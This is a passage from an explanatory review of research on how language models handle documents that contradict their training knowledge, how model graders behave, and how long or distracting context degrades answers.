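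A model that fails on an altered problem may be giving the answer it memorized for the original. Or it may have a general habit, such as looking for a trick in anything that sounds like a riddle, or treating "+" as addition even when the prompt defines it differently. Both explanations predict lower scores on altered versions of well-known problems.

To tell these two causes apart, researchers could write new riddles, keep them off the internet, and then make versions with the tricks removed. Suppose a model's accuracy drops by $D_{\text{known}}$ between well-known riddles and their altered versions, and by $D_{\text{new}}$ between the new riddles and theirs. If remembered questions are the whole cause, $D_{\text{new}}$ should be about zero, since the model has no old answer to retrieve. If a general habit is the whole cause, the model should look for tricks about equally often in the altered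 versions of both. Accuracy alone could mislead, because the model may also solve fewer of the unaltered new riddles than of the well-known ones, which would make $D_{\text{new}}$ smaller.

Existing results suggest that both causes contribute. The memory test for riddles and the hidden rules in Terminal-Bench suggest that models remember the questions. There is also evidence for the other cause, since Qwen3.5 could recite only one of the 30 riddles almost word for word but looked for a trick in roughly 40% of its responses to the altered ones. However, it closely paraphrased many of the riddles, so it may have remembered more than one.

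The redefined symbols are better evidence of a general habit. Even a model that had memorised a program's output under the usual rules should have done well with unfamiliar letters, which leave the output unchanged, and no worse with swapped symbols than a model that ignored the rules. The swapped programs add a conflict with the meaning that "+" has almost everywhere. The study would be more conclusive if it also reported how many of the wrong answers matched the usual meanings.

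Leaked questions mainly inflate published scores, and developers can remove them from the training data or write new tests. A general habit can also mislead a model on a text that nobody has published. Mira's company handbook is private, so no model has memorised the answer to her question about leave, and a leaked test can't be the reason if the assistant answers 28 from the altered handbook.

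## When a document contradicts what the model learned

Early experiments on this kind of conflict seemed to give opposite results. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) found that models often gave the answer they had learned in training instead of the one in the passage. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models nearly always followed the passage. Much of the difference comes from how the two groups wrote their passages.

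### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre and colleagues trained T5, an older Google model, to answer questions from a retrieved passage, and tested it on real passages in which they had replaced the answer with another name. In one, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". Among questions it had answered correctly from the original passage, T5 kept its original answer up to 20% of the time when trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and up to 75% of the time when trained on questions about news articles. It often gave some third answer.

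To compare models, researchers use the memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

Here $f_m$ is how often the model gives its learned answer and $f_c$ is how often it gives the one in the context. The ratio leaves out any other answer. For T5, it was 27% on new questions whose answers had also appeared in its training questions, but only 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. This fits the shallow-pattern view, since the model ignored the passage mainly on questions whose answers it had practised. On those questions, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

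But T5 also relied more on memory if its training had paired questions with poorly chosen passages, which often lacked the answer. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data, the 27% fell to 2%. The model also improved by 7 percentage points on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers. So training can teach a model to favor a passage over its memory.

Xie and colleagues suspected that swapping names made passages incoherent. In one of their examples, the altered passage describes London as the capital of the US and the site of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answers "Washington D.C." They therefore had ChatGPT write contrary passages from scratch. One names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a royal palace there and a listing on a government website. The models chose between their own answer,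 the passage's answer and "uncertain". When the models saw two such passages and none supporting their own answer, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

Xie and colleagues also tested the same models on passages with swapped names, and the models then often kept their own answers. Much of the difference in results must therefore come from how the passages were written. The models' acceptance of the other passages counts against any claim that models always favor what they memorized, but it is weak evidence of reasoning, because those passages stated the answer and a model could have just repeated it.

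### Real documents

The contrary passages in both experiments were artificial, and they often contradicted a correct answer with a false one. People who give a model documents mostly hope the documents will correct its mistakes. For *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) collected questions that models got wrong from memory, then supplied a real document with the right answer. One model answered that Nikola Tesla had malaria in 1873, while the document gave cholera.

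Across six sets of questions, three open-weight models kept their wrong answers in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases when a document contradicted them, and made other mistakes far more often. Llama 2 7B, for example, gave the right answer 77% of the time on average, kept its wrong answer 1.6% of the time, and switched to a different wrong answer 21% of the time. Most of its errors therefore seem to come from misreading the document rather than repeating what it had learned.

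These rates may be low partly because models often have learned their wrong answers only weakly. But a model can learn an outdated fact well, such as the name of a leader who has just left office after twenty years, because the training text will have repeated it many times.

Models were also more likely to keep a wrong answer they had learned when it appeared in the document. For example, one document names Coldplay as the main act at a Super Bowl halftime show and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model's learned answer was Beyoncé. To check whether the wrong answer's presence was the cause, Kortukov and colleagues added it after the document with the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept rose from 1.4% to 12.5%. This is a clear case of shallow pattern use, because the added text was labelled as unrelated and contained no evidence. The model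 still answered 70% of the questions correctly.

### One conflict in five tasks

Whether a model *should* follow a passage depends on what the user asked for. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) therefore put the same conflicts into tasks that call for different sources of information. For questions with two or more acceptable answers, they identified the answer each model gave consistently. One question was what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model's answer is ejected boulders, a plausible contrary passage might attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity, while the implausible version attributes them to a dance party.

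The models had to do one of five things:

- copy the sentence that answers the question
- answer only from the passage
- answer only from their own knowledge, with the passage there as a distraction
- give both the passage's answer and their own
- answer from two passages that disagree, with no instruction about which to trust

Sun and colleagues tested five open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a copying task and on multiple-choice tasks, in which the models wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. When the passage contradicted what the models had learned, they did worse on every task except copying.

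When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its own knowledge, the largest such gap of any model in the study. When it had to answer from its own knowledge alone, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible passage that contradicted it and 71.8% with an implausible one. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

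The copying task helps explain the first result. The models could copy the sentence about the dance party about as well as any other, so they could evidently find it, but they had more trouble when they had to accept it and answer from it. This fits the view that models have the ability but use it unreliably, and it also supports the weak form of the shallow-pattern view.

The fall to 33.7% is less serious than it looks, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the model's earlier one. The plausible passages came from the original question sets, where both answers were acceptable, so a model that switched had disobeyed its instructions but had not necessarily given a false answer.

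Sun and colleagues also tried stronger instructions, which changed the scores but not the pattern. They then lengthened the plausible passages, either by adding an explanation of why the model's view was wrong or by repeating the passage to the same length. The explanations made models follow the passage more, which helped when they had to use only the passage and hurt when they had to use only their own knowledge. Repetition helped about as much on the first task and hurt less on the second. Repeating a passage adds no evidence, so some of the models' tendency to follow it must have depended on the amount of text.

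### Fame and prior commitment

A conflict can also arise mid-conversation, after the model has already answered. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each contrary document was a single sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a little-known film actually directed by Gus Trikonis.

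In the simplest condition, the sentence came just before the question. In another, the prompt began by stating the model's previous answer. In a third, that answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier message. In a smaller experiment with 100 of the facts, models were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

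| Model | Statement alone | Told "You said…" | After its own earlier answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document less often after they had given an answer in an earlier message. Telling them what they had said had much less effect. Jeripity Venkata concludes that an answer in the model's own earlier message puts its memory in real competition with the document. However, the message after that answer also included the words "New source disagrees", which the other prompts did not, so some of the drop may come from pointing out the conflict. DeepSeek's figure is also harder to interpret because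 the model gave neither answer in a quarter of those cases.

Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly without a document, so the 99.1% also includes many facts it hadn't learned. Someone who doesn't know who directed a film has little reason to doubt a sentence that names the director. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude still followed the lone statement 98.7% of the time on the most famous third of the facts.

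Fame mattered much more after the model had committed itself. Jeripity Venkata measured it by the monthly Wikipedia page views $v$ of the film, book or person in question, as a rough guide to how often the fact appeared in training. The model for the probability $P$ of following the document was

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(v+1)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. For GPT-5.5, $\beta_1$ was −0.376, so each extra unit of log popularity multiplied the odds of following the document by

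$$e^{-0.376} \approx 0.69$$

One unit means about 2.7 times as many page views, so ten times as many is 2.3 units, which multiplies the odds of following the document by about 0.42. Suppose GPT-5.5 follows the document 95% of the time for an obscure film, which is odds of 19 to 1. The odds would fall to about 8 to 1, or 89%, for a film with ten times the page views, and to 3.4 to 1, or 77%, for one with a hundred times. The actual rates were 94.6% for the least famous third of the facts and 71.0% for the most famous third.

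When the statement stood alone, a fact's fame made almost no difference except for Llama, which followed the statement 95% of the time for the least famous facts and 72% for the most famous. Llama resisted some statements because they were implausible. The false answers were drawn at random, and one named an Assyrian king of about 1800 BC as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 facts on which Llama had resisted the lone statement, the effect of fame after commitment weakened but did not disappear.

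The last column of the table is the most informative about ability. Claude followed nearly every statement by default but fewer than one in twelve when told to use its own knowledge, so it had the learned answer available all along. Llama and DeepSeek also responded to this instruction, but much less. When told to use *only* the document, all five models did so almost every time. These results support the view that models can use either source but don't reliably pick the one the task requires. They also fit the pattern-use view of reasoning, in which the question is what determines which learned pattern a model selects.

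### Why the two studies of 2026 differ

These results seem to contradict those of Sun and colleagues, but the tests were very different, and GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.2, which may also explain some of the discrepancy. When told to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 rarely followed the document, while GPT-5.2 often gave up its own answer. When told to use only the document, GPT-5.5 always did so, while GPT-5.2 was much less accurate if the content was implausible.

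The passages differed in plausibility. A real passage that supports a defensible answer is harder to dismiss than a bare sentence containing a randomly chosen name. The least plausible claims, such as one about a dance party on Phobos, are harder to accept than one that names the wrong film director.

The answer format probably mattered too. Jeripity Venkata's models answered in their own words, and the document gave the name in almost the same terms as the question. Answering from the document alone was therefore close to copying, which Sun and colleagues' models could also do. In a multiple-choice test, by contrast, the learned answer is usually one of the options, and Kortukov and colleagues found that models return to a learned answer more often when it appears in the prompt. But the format can't be decisive by itself, since Xie and colleagues' models also chose from a list and mostly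 followed the passage.

Finally, Jeripity Venkata's instruction to use the model's own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors. Neither study varied plausibility, format and instructions separately, so the relative importance of these factors is unknown.

A newer experiment supports the role of plausibility and avoids the problem of facts that the model never knew. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) used 86 advanced questions on psychology, economics and health that all five tested models had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, an AI system wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting a plausible wrong answer. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models then answered the questions with the article in context. Across all five models combined, most responses gave the article's answer.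 The models rejected the passage's answer much more often on FaithEval, an older test whose passages openly contradict common sense.

### Models as graders

Researchers often use one model to grade another's answers. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and judges whether the two answers match. When the reference contradicts what the grader learned in training, there is a context-memory conflict, and the grader should follow the reference.

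Sun and colleagues noticed the problem in a question about whether people can treat a toothache at home. The altered passage said yes and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes", and the model under test repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o, the grader, marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Most people would want a medical assistant to reject such advice, but the grader was only supposed to compare the answer with the reference.

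They measured the problem on 50 answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The grader's agreement with people was 0.79, and people's agreement with each other was 0.90. If chance agreement was 50%, this means about five disagreements in 50 for the grader and two or three for the people, which is a small difference to draw conclusions from. Sun and colleagues suggested that stronger models might be worse graders because they know more, but did not test this.

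*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with plausible or unrelated wrong ones and checked whether 13 graders still compared answers with the reference. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the plausible substitute was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and the unrelated one was Joyce John II, who wasn't a footballer. Each grader judged one answer that matched the reference and one that didn't. The table shows the accuracy of four graders on science questions before and after the swap.

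| Grader | Unrelated substitute | Plausible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

A grader that relied only on its own knowledge would score zero after a swap, because it would accept the original answer and reject the one that matched the new reference. A grader that rejected everything would score 50%, and GPT-4o and Qwen scored about that with unrelated substitutes. The main error was rejecting answers that matched the reference.

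When the substitute matched the answer the grader had learned, the drop almost vanished. The graders could therefore do the comparison, and the conflict with memory caused most of the drop. Famous substitutes also caused more errors than obscure ones. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, T5 had accepted famous substitutes more readily, at least on familiar questions. The tasks may explain the reversal, since T5 had to produce the name, while a grader has to approve it and has learned more facts about a famous person that would rule that person out as the answer.

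These results only partly support the worry about stronger models. Among models without thinking mode, larger ones were sometimes worse, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four question sets. Thinking mode removed most of Qwen's loss, as one would expect if models reason unreliably. Asking graders to reason step by step did not solve the problem, and working step by step had also not helped Llama with the swapped program symbols.

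A weak grader can distort research on grounding by marking grounded answers as wrong. If a test used Mira's altered handbook, with 22 days as the reference answer, a grader that had learned that long service adds leave might reject the correct answer. The models under test would then appear to ignore the handbook more than they do. Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to avoid this problem, but such questions show the model the learned answer as one of the options.

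### Which source should win

Most of these experiments treat either the document or what the model learned as correct by definition. Outside an experiment, the user has to decide which to trust, often without knowing that they disagree. The answer "Néma," for example, is grounded in the passage but false.

For a reader who only wants the truth, the choice should depend on how sure they already were and how trustworthy the document is. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

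$$\text{odds after reading} = L \times \text{odds before reading}$$

The odds are for the document's answer being right, and $L$ is how many times more likely the document would be to give that answer if it were true than if it were false. Suppose $L$ is 20 and there are only two possible answers. A reader who was 80% sure of the other answer starts with odds of 1 to 4 for the document's answer. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 5 to 1, so the reader should believe the document with 83% confidence. A reader who was 99% sure of the other answer should believe the document with only 17% confidence.

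A sensible reader would give up obscure facts more easily than famous ones and believe plausible documents more than absurd ones. Models do both, so when nobody has told them which source to use, this behaviour is poor evidence that they rely on shallow patterns. It is a fault when the instructions specify the source, as they did when GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage. Following a name labelled as unrelated, or a claim because many paragraphs repeat it, is a fault whether or not the instructions specify a source.

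Some documents also help create the facts they describe, which gives them special authority over those facts. Mira's leave is whatever her company's handbook says it is, barring a misprint or a conflict with her contract. General knowledge about what employers usually offer can't outweigh the handbook, so the assistant should answer 22 however unusual the rule is. The handbook has no such authority over the capital of France or the right dose of a painkiller in its first-aid chapter. The model's memory may be the better source for such facts, and an error in the dose could do harm.

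This makes a fixed rule such as "always follow the document" unattractive. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods for making models rely more or less on their context, from rewritten prompts and further training to changes inside the model, using relevant, conflicting and irrelevant documents. Most methods struggled to handle all three types, and a method that helped models ignore irrelevant text could make them worse at using relevant text. Many also scored better on simple artificial data than on realistic data. The test counts following a conflicting document as a success, so it doesn't measure whether a model can tell when a document is wrong.

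Luo and colleagues argue that, besides choosing an answer, a model should tell the user about the conflict and make clear which parts of its answer come from the document. In their multiple-choice test, only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted it considerably more often in their written reasoning than in their answers, so they sometimes detected the conflict without telling the user. Models that did mention it were much more likely to keep the right answer, though Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the conflict and followed the false article anyway.

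Luo and colleagues also gave the models more realistic tasks, such as using a false document to write a personal blog post or an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to complete the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. As the false documents became more plausible, the share of responses that mentioned a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. Users therefore got the fewest warnings about the errors they were least likely to notice. AI models judged both the documents' plausibility and the responses, so the exact figures are subject to some of the problems of model graders.

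Strictly speaking, a warning from memory breaks the second of Lee, Joo and colleagues' conditions for a grounded answer, which forbids adding anything that isn't in the context. But a warning clearly labelled as the model's own doesn't misrepresent the document. The assistant could tell Mira that the handbook gives her 22 days and add that reducing leave for long service is unusual, so she may want to check the rule with her employer. It could not warn her about a misprint that gave her 25 days instead of the 27 in her contract, because both numbers are ordinary and neither would conflict with its memory.

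## How length, position and irrelevant text affect answers

The documents in those experiments ranged from a single sentence to an encyclopedia-style article. Mira's handbook has 300 pages, and the rules that determine her leave could be anywhere in it. To find out whether a model makes worse use of the same evidence when more text surrounds it, researchers have to add text without changing the task. This is hard because extra text often adds similar-looking passages or makes the task more work.

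### Early tests and what they controlled

In Needle in a Haystack, a test from 2023, the tester hides one sentence in a long collection of essays and asks the model about it, varying the length of the text and the position of the sentence. The question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence, so the model only has to match them. Recent models had near-perfect scores by mid-2025, according to *Context Rot* (2025), a study by Chroma, which sells retrieval software.

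*Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) controlled position more closely. The researchers gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that document appeared. Models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle.

RULER (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) controlled length by using tasks that can be generated at any size. Some hide several needles in the text, and others require counting words across all of it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o two of RULER's question sets. As the length increased from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, its score fell from 90.4% to 88.2% on the easier set and from 71.2% to 63.2% on the harder one.

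NoLiMa (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removed the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. For example, one question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Models got much worse at such questions as the text grew. However, a model can't answer the Helsinki question unless it knows that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge of this kind, so the test measures both how well models find information in long text and what they already know.

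### How extra text dilutes attention

The attention formula gives one reason to expect trouble. Suppose a single attention head scores the relevant token $\Delta$ above $N$ competitors, which all have the same score. Softmax then gives the relevant token a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + N}$$

If $\Delta$ is 8, then $e^{\Delta}$ is about 2,981. With 1,000 competitors the weight is 2,981/3,981, or 0.75. With 100,000 competitors it is 0.03. Solving for the margin gives

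$$\Delta = \ln N + \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

To keep the relevant token's weight at 0.75 with a hundred times as many competing tokens, an attention head needs a score margin larger by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for competitors with random scores. If the relevant token's score stays fixed, its weight goes to zero as the text grows.

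Developers can counter this by making attention sharper in longer texts. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, let a small model learn its own multiplier for the scores at each length up to 1,024 tokens. The multipliers it learned grew with the logarithm of the length, much as the formula suggests they should. Nakanishi then built this in by multiplying every score by $s \ln N$, where $s$ is a number the model learns. The weight becomes roughly

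$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + N^{\,1 - s\Delta}}$$

which rises with length if $s\Delta$ is greater than 1. YaRN, a method for extending a model's context window, also adjusts sharpness to length, as *TabICLv2* (2026) notes. Other designs give irrelevant tokens no weight at all. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), a replacement for softmax keeps the weight on a fixed number of high-scoring tokens constant however long the text is.

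Even without such measures, the calculation would predict poorly, because real competitors don't have equal scores. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that the sharpening a head needs depends on how many competitors score close to the top. In the example above, each ordinary competitor adds 1 to the denominator, while a lookalike that scores only 1 below the relevant token adds $e^7$, or about 1,097. Three lookalikes therefore add more than 3,000 ordinary competitors, so a few lines on leave for part-time staff could interfere more than a whole chapter on parking. The calculation also leaves out that a model has many heads and layers, and a later layer may need only a faint signal.

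Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a working model. They trained a small version of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, to identify which document in a collection answers a query, using collections of 256 documents. On MS MARCO, a set of search queries, the model identified the right document 95.8% of the time among 500 documents, but only 0.2% of the time among 10,000, or about a million tokens. At one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only about a third, so material from the wrong documents had largely replaced material from the right one.

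Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the collection's size raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. The right document still received less than 2% of that layer's attention, so a small weight can be enough. Shortlisting 256 documents partway through the model's layers gave slightly higher accuracy, 18.8%.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same collections. A conventional search system fell almost as far, from 95.5% to 20.2%, even though it compares the query with each document separately and so has no attention to dilute. The larger collections contain more near-matches, which make the right document harder to pick out by any method, so Gemini's drop isn't clear evidence of dilution. The small model's collapse is clearer on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. With 10,000 documents, conventional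 search still found the right one 79.5% of the time, while the small model found it 0.5% of the time. With a shortlist, the small model reached 78.5%.

### The same question in more text

Chroma tested 18 models from 2025 and earlier by asking the same questions while lengthening the surrounding text. The company has a commercial interest in the result, because its software selects short passages for models to read, but it released its code. Accuracy fell with length in every experiment. It fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the hidden sentence containing the answer, though the better models answered even those questions well in short texts.

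In one question, Chroma asked models what the best writing advice from a college classmate had been. The correct answer in the text was to write every week. Chroma added distractors, such as advice from a college professor to write every day and advice from a high school classmate to write each essay in three styles. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer texts. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Replying that there is no answer leaves out needed facts but adds nothing false, so it fails only one of Lee, Joo and colleagues' two conditions for grounding.

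Diluted attention in a single head can't explain why distractors did more harm in longer texts. Filler reduces the weights of the right sentence and the distractor in the same proportion, so the right sentence still gets more weight. Something else must change with length, such as how later layers use the weakened signals.

Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays, and all 18 models did better than with the essays in their original order. The amount of text was the same, so length can't have caused the difference, and Chroma has no explanation for it.

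In a more realistic experiment, the models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations. They saw either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Given the whole history, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 said that it contained no dates for a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, although both dates were there. Thinking mode improved results with both versions, but the models still did better with the short one.

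The whole history also contains distractors, so these results don't isolate length. Du and colleagues came closer by putting all the evidence for a problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with padding between them. They separately checked whether the model could recite the problem. With 30,000 tokens of essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

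They then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which resemble nothing in the question. The two small open-weight models still lost accuracy on every task. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic with 30,000 spaces, 1 point on multiple-choice questions, and nothing on simple sums, but Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school arithmetic.

In the strictest version, the small models could not attend to the padding. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 still fell from 97% to 47% when the list and the question were 30,000 positions apart. Dilution can't explain the drop, because hidden padding gets no weight. The likely cause is distance, since training provides little practice at linking words that are far apart. Mohsin and colleagues report that in one large collection of web text, fewer than 5% of the word pairs in a 2,048-token window were close to the maximum distance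 apart.

Du and colleagues also moved the evidence next to the question and put the spaces in front of both. Accuracy fell by up to 20% with 30,000 spaces. Distance can't explain that loss, but dilution might, because the model could attend to the spaces. They conclude that length itself hurts performance. It seems more accurate to say that length hurts performance in at least two ways, since each experiment removed one possible cause and left the other. An experiment that removed both would differ little from the original short problem, because these models mostly encode the distance between words rather than their absolute positions.

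### Near misses and growing workloads

Tests from 2026 use newer models and harder tasks. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes PredicateLongBench, which uses lists of about 26,000 random strings of letters, or roughly 128,000 tokens. Each list contains one run of five consecutive strings in alphabetical order, which the model has to find. Jain and Velingker kept the length fixed and changed other features, which they call axes of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with high reasoning effort.

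| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find the run of five, with eight near misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, with the near misses grouped near the run | 98 | 70 | 64 |

The second task has the same answer as the first, but the model also has to rule out anything longer. The tasks also vary in how much computation they require. GPT-5.4 scored 95% when it could check each word separately for certain letters, but 62% when it had to compare neighbouring words. A third difference is the number of places to search. With shorter words, 60,000 of them fit into the same number of tokens, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. The model could write up to 128,000 tokens in both of these cases.

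All scores in the table come from runs limited to 16,000 tokens, and most failures occurred because the model reached that limit. A score near zero therefore often means that the model had not finished searching. A higher limit raised GPT-5.4's scores on the harder versions too, but they never reached its score on the basic version.

The effect of the scattered near misses is puzzling. Each is a run of five words in order except for one swapped pair in the middle. Two of the 120 possible orders of five words fit this description, so a random list of 26,000 words should already contain about 430 such runs. Adding eight more should hardly affect a careful search. In word lists from real documents, scattered near misses had much less effect. Claude's score fell from 61% to 49%, and GPT-5.4's stayed at 36%. The sharp drop in the table may therefore depend on some detail of the artificial lists.

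*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests agents, which gather information with tools instead of receiving it all at once. In one task, an agent collects exam dates from a course website and a mailbox and enters them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the website and mailbox grow. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, grouped by the number of tokens it would take to read everything relevant.

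| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

The results in the last column partly reflect window size, because Claude's window held 200,000 tokens and DeepSeek's held 130,000, and the oldest text was dropped when a window filled up.

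The drop also overstates the effect of length, because a bigger mailbox can mean more exams to enter. Each extra exam is another chance to make a mistake, even if the agent is as reliable on each one as before, just as taller towers in the Apple puzzles require more steps that could go wrong.

In one failure that Zeng and colleagues describe, an agent looked at the first 100 of more than 200 products in a shop, found none that met the conditions and stopped, so it never had the evidence in its context. In another, an agent correctly read a vibration level of 1.61 from a machine's records but later wrote it down as 2.46. Only the second is a failure of grounding in the strict sense, because the right number was in the context.

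All the models in these two tests date from early 2026 or earlier, so the scores don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### Where the evidence is

Later studies have found the pattern from *Lost in the Middle* in some settings but not in others. Chroma placed its hidden sentences at 11 depths and found no notable difference between them. In another Chroma experiment, models had to copy a long string of one repeated word with a single different word in it. They were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning.

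Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *SynthDocBench*, tested how a chart's position in a long report affects accuracy. The reports were artificial, averaged 51 pages and were shown to the models as page images. The questions asked for values from the charts. Five of the eight models did worst on charts in the middle third of the report. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, got 82% right in the first third, 64% in the middle and 66% in the last. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 79%, 72% and 78%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 42% to 34% to 30%.

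Each third had only about 200 questions, so Gemini's dip could be chance, though Qwen's is too large for that. The thirds also had different charts and questions. *Lost in the Middle* made a fairer comparison by moving the same document to different positions. The evidence suggests that position affects some models on some tasks, but it doesn't support a general rule that models perform worse on information in the middle of a text.

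### What a loss from length implies

If length alone lowers accuracy, the model seems to have the evidence and the ability to do the task but fail to use them together. Du and colleagues tested this by having a model first recite the relevant text and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as padding in the original prompt, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on school arithmetic from 35.5% to 66.7%. Recitation helped a little even without padding, but most of the gain must come from removing the extra text. The same model solved more of the problems once that text was gone, as the view that models reason unreliably predicts.

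The harm from distractors fits shallow pattern use better. When all four distractors were present, wrong answers from the models Chroma tested often repeated one of two distractors, including the advice from high school. A model that matches the question to similar wording would make this mistake, because the high school sentence differs from the right one only in details that matter to the question. But the same models usually found the right sentence in short texts, even when it had little in common with the question, so they could do more than match similar wording.

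The effect of distance fits both views. Proponents of the shallow-pattern view predicted that models would do worse in situations rare in training, and long distances between related words are rare. However, a system that learned to reason mostly over short distances would have the same weakness. Comparing neutral padding with lookalike text of the same length separates the two views more clearly. Chroma's results show that both kinds of text make answers worse, which suggests that long documents cause two different kinds of failure.

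Length and misleading passages call for different remedies. If Mira gives the assistant only the leave chapter, she removes most of the length. But the chapter still contains the rule for part-time staff, which is one of the passages most likely to mislead the assistant. A search that selects passages that resemble her question would probably keep that rule too.

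## Combining information from several documents or messages

Even if a search returned exactly the right passages, the assistant would still have to combine them. To work out that Mira has 21 days of leave left, it needs six facts: her full-time status, the basic 25 days, the 3 extra days for long service, her six years of service, the 9 days she first reported taking, and her correction to 7.

Suppose the assistant uses each fact correctly 95% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of getting all six right is

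$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74$$

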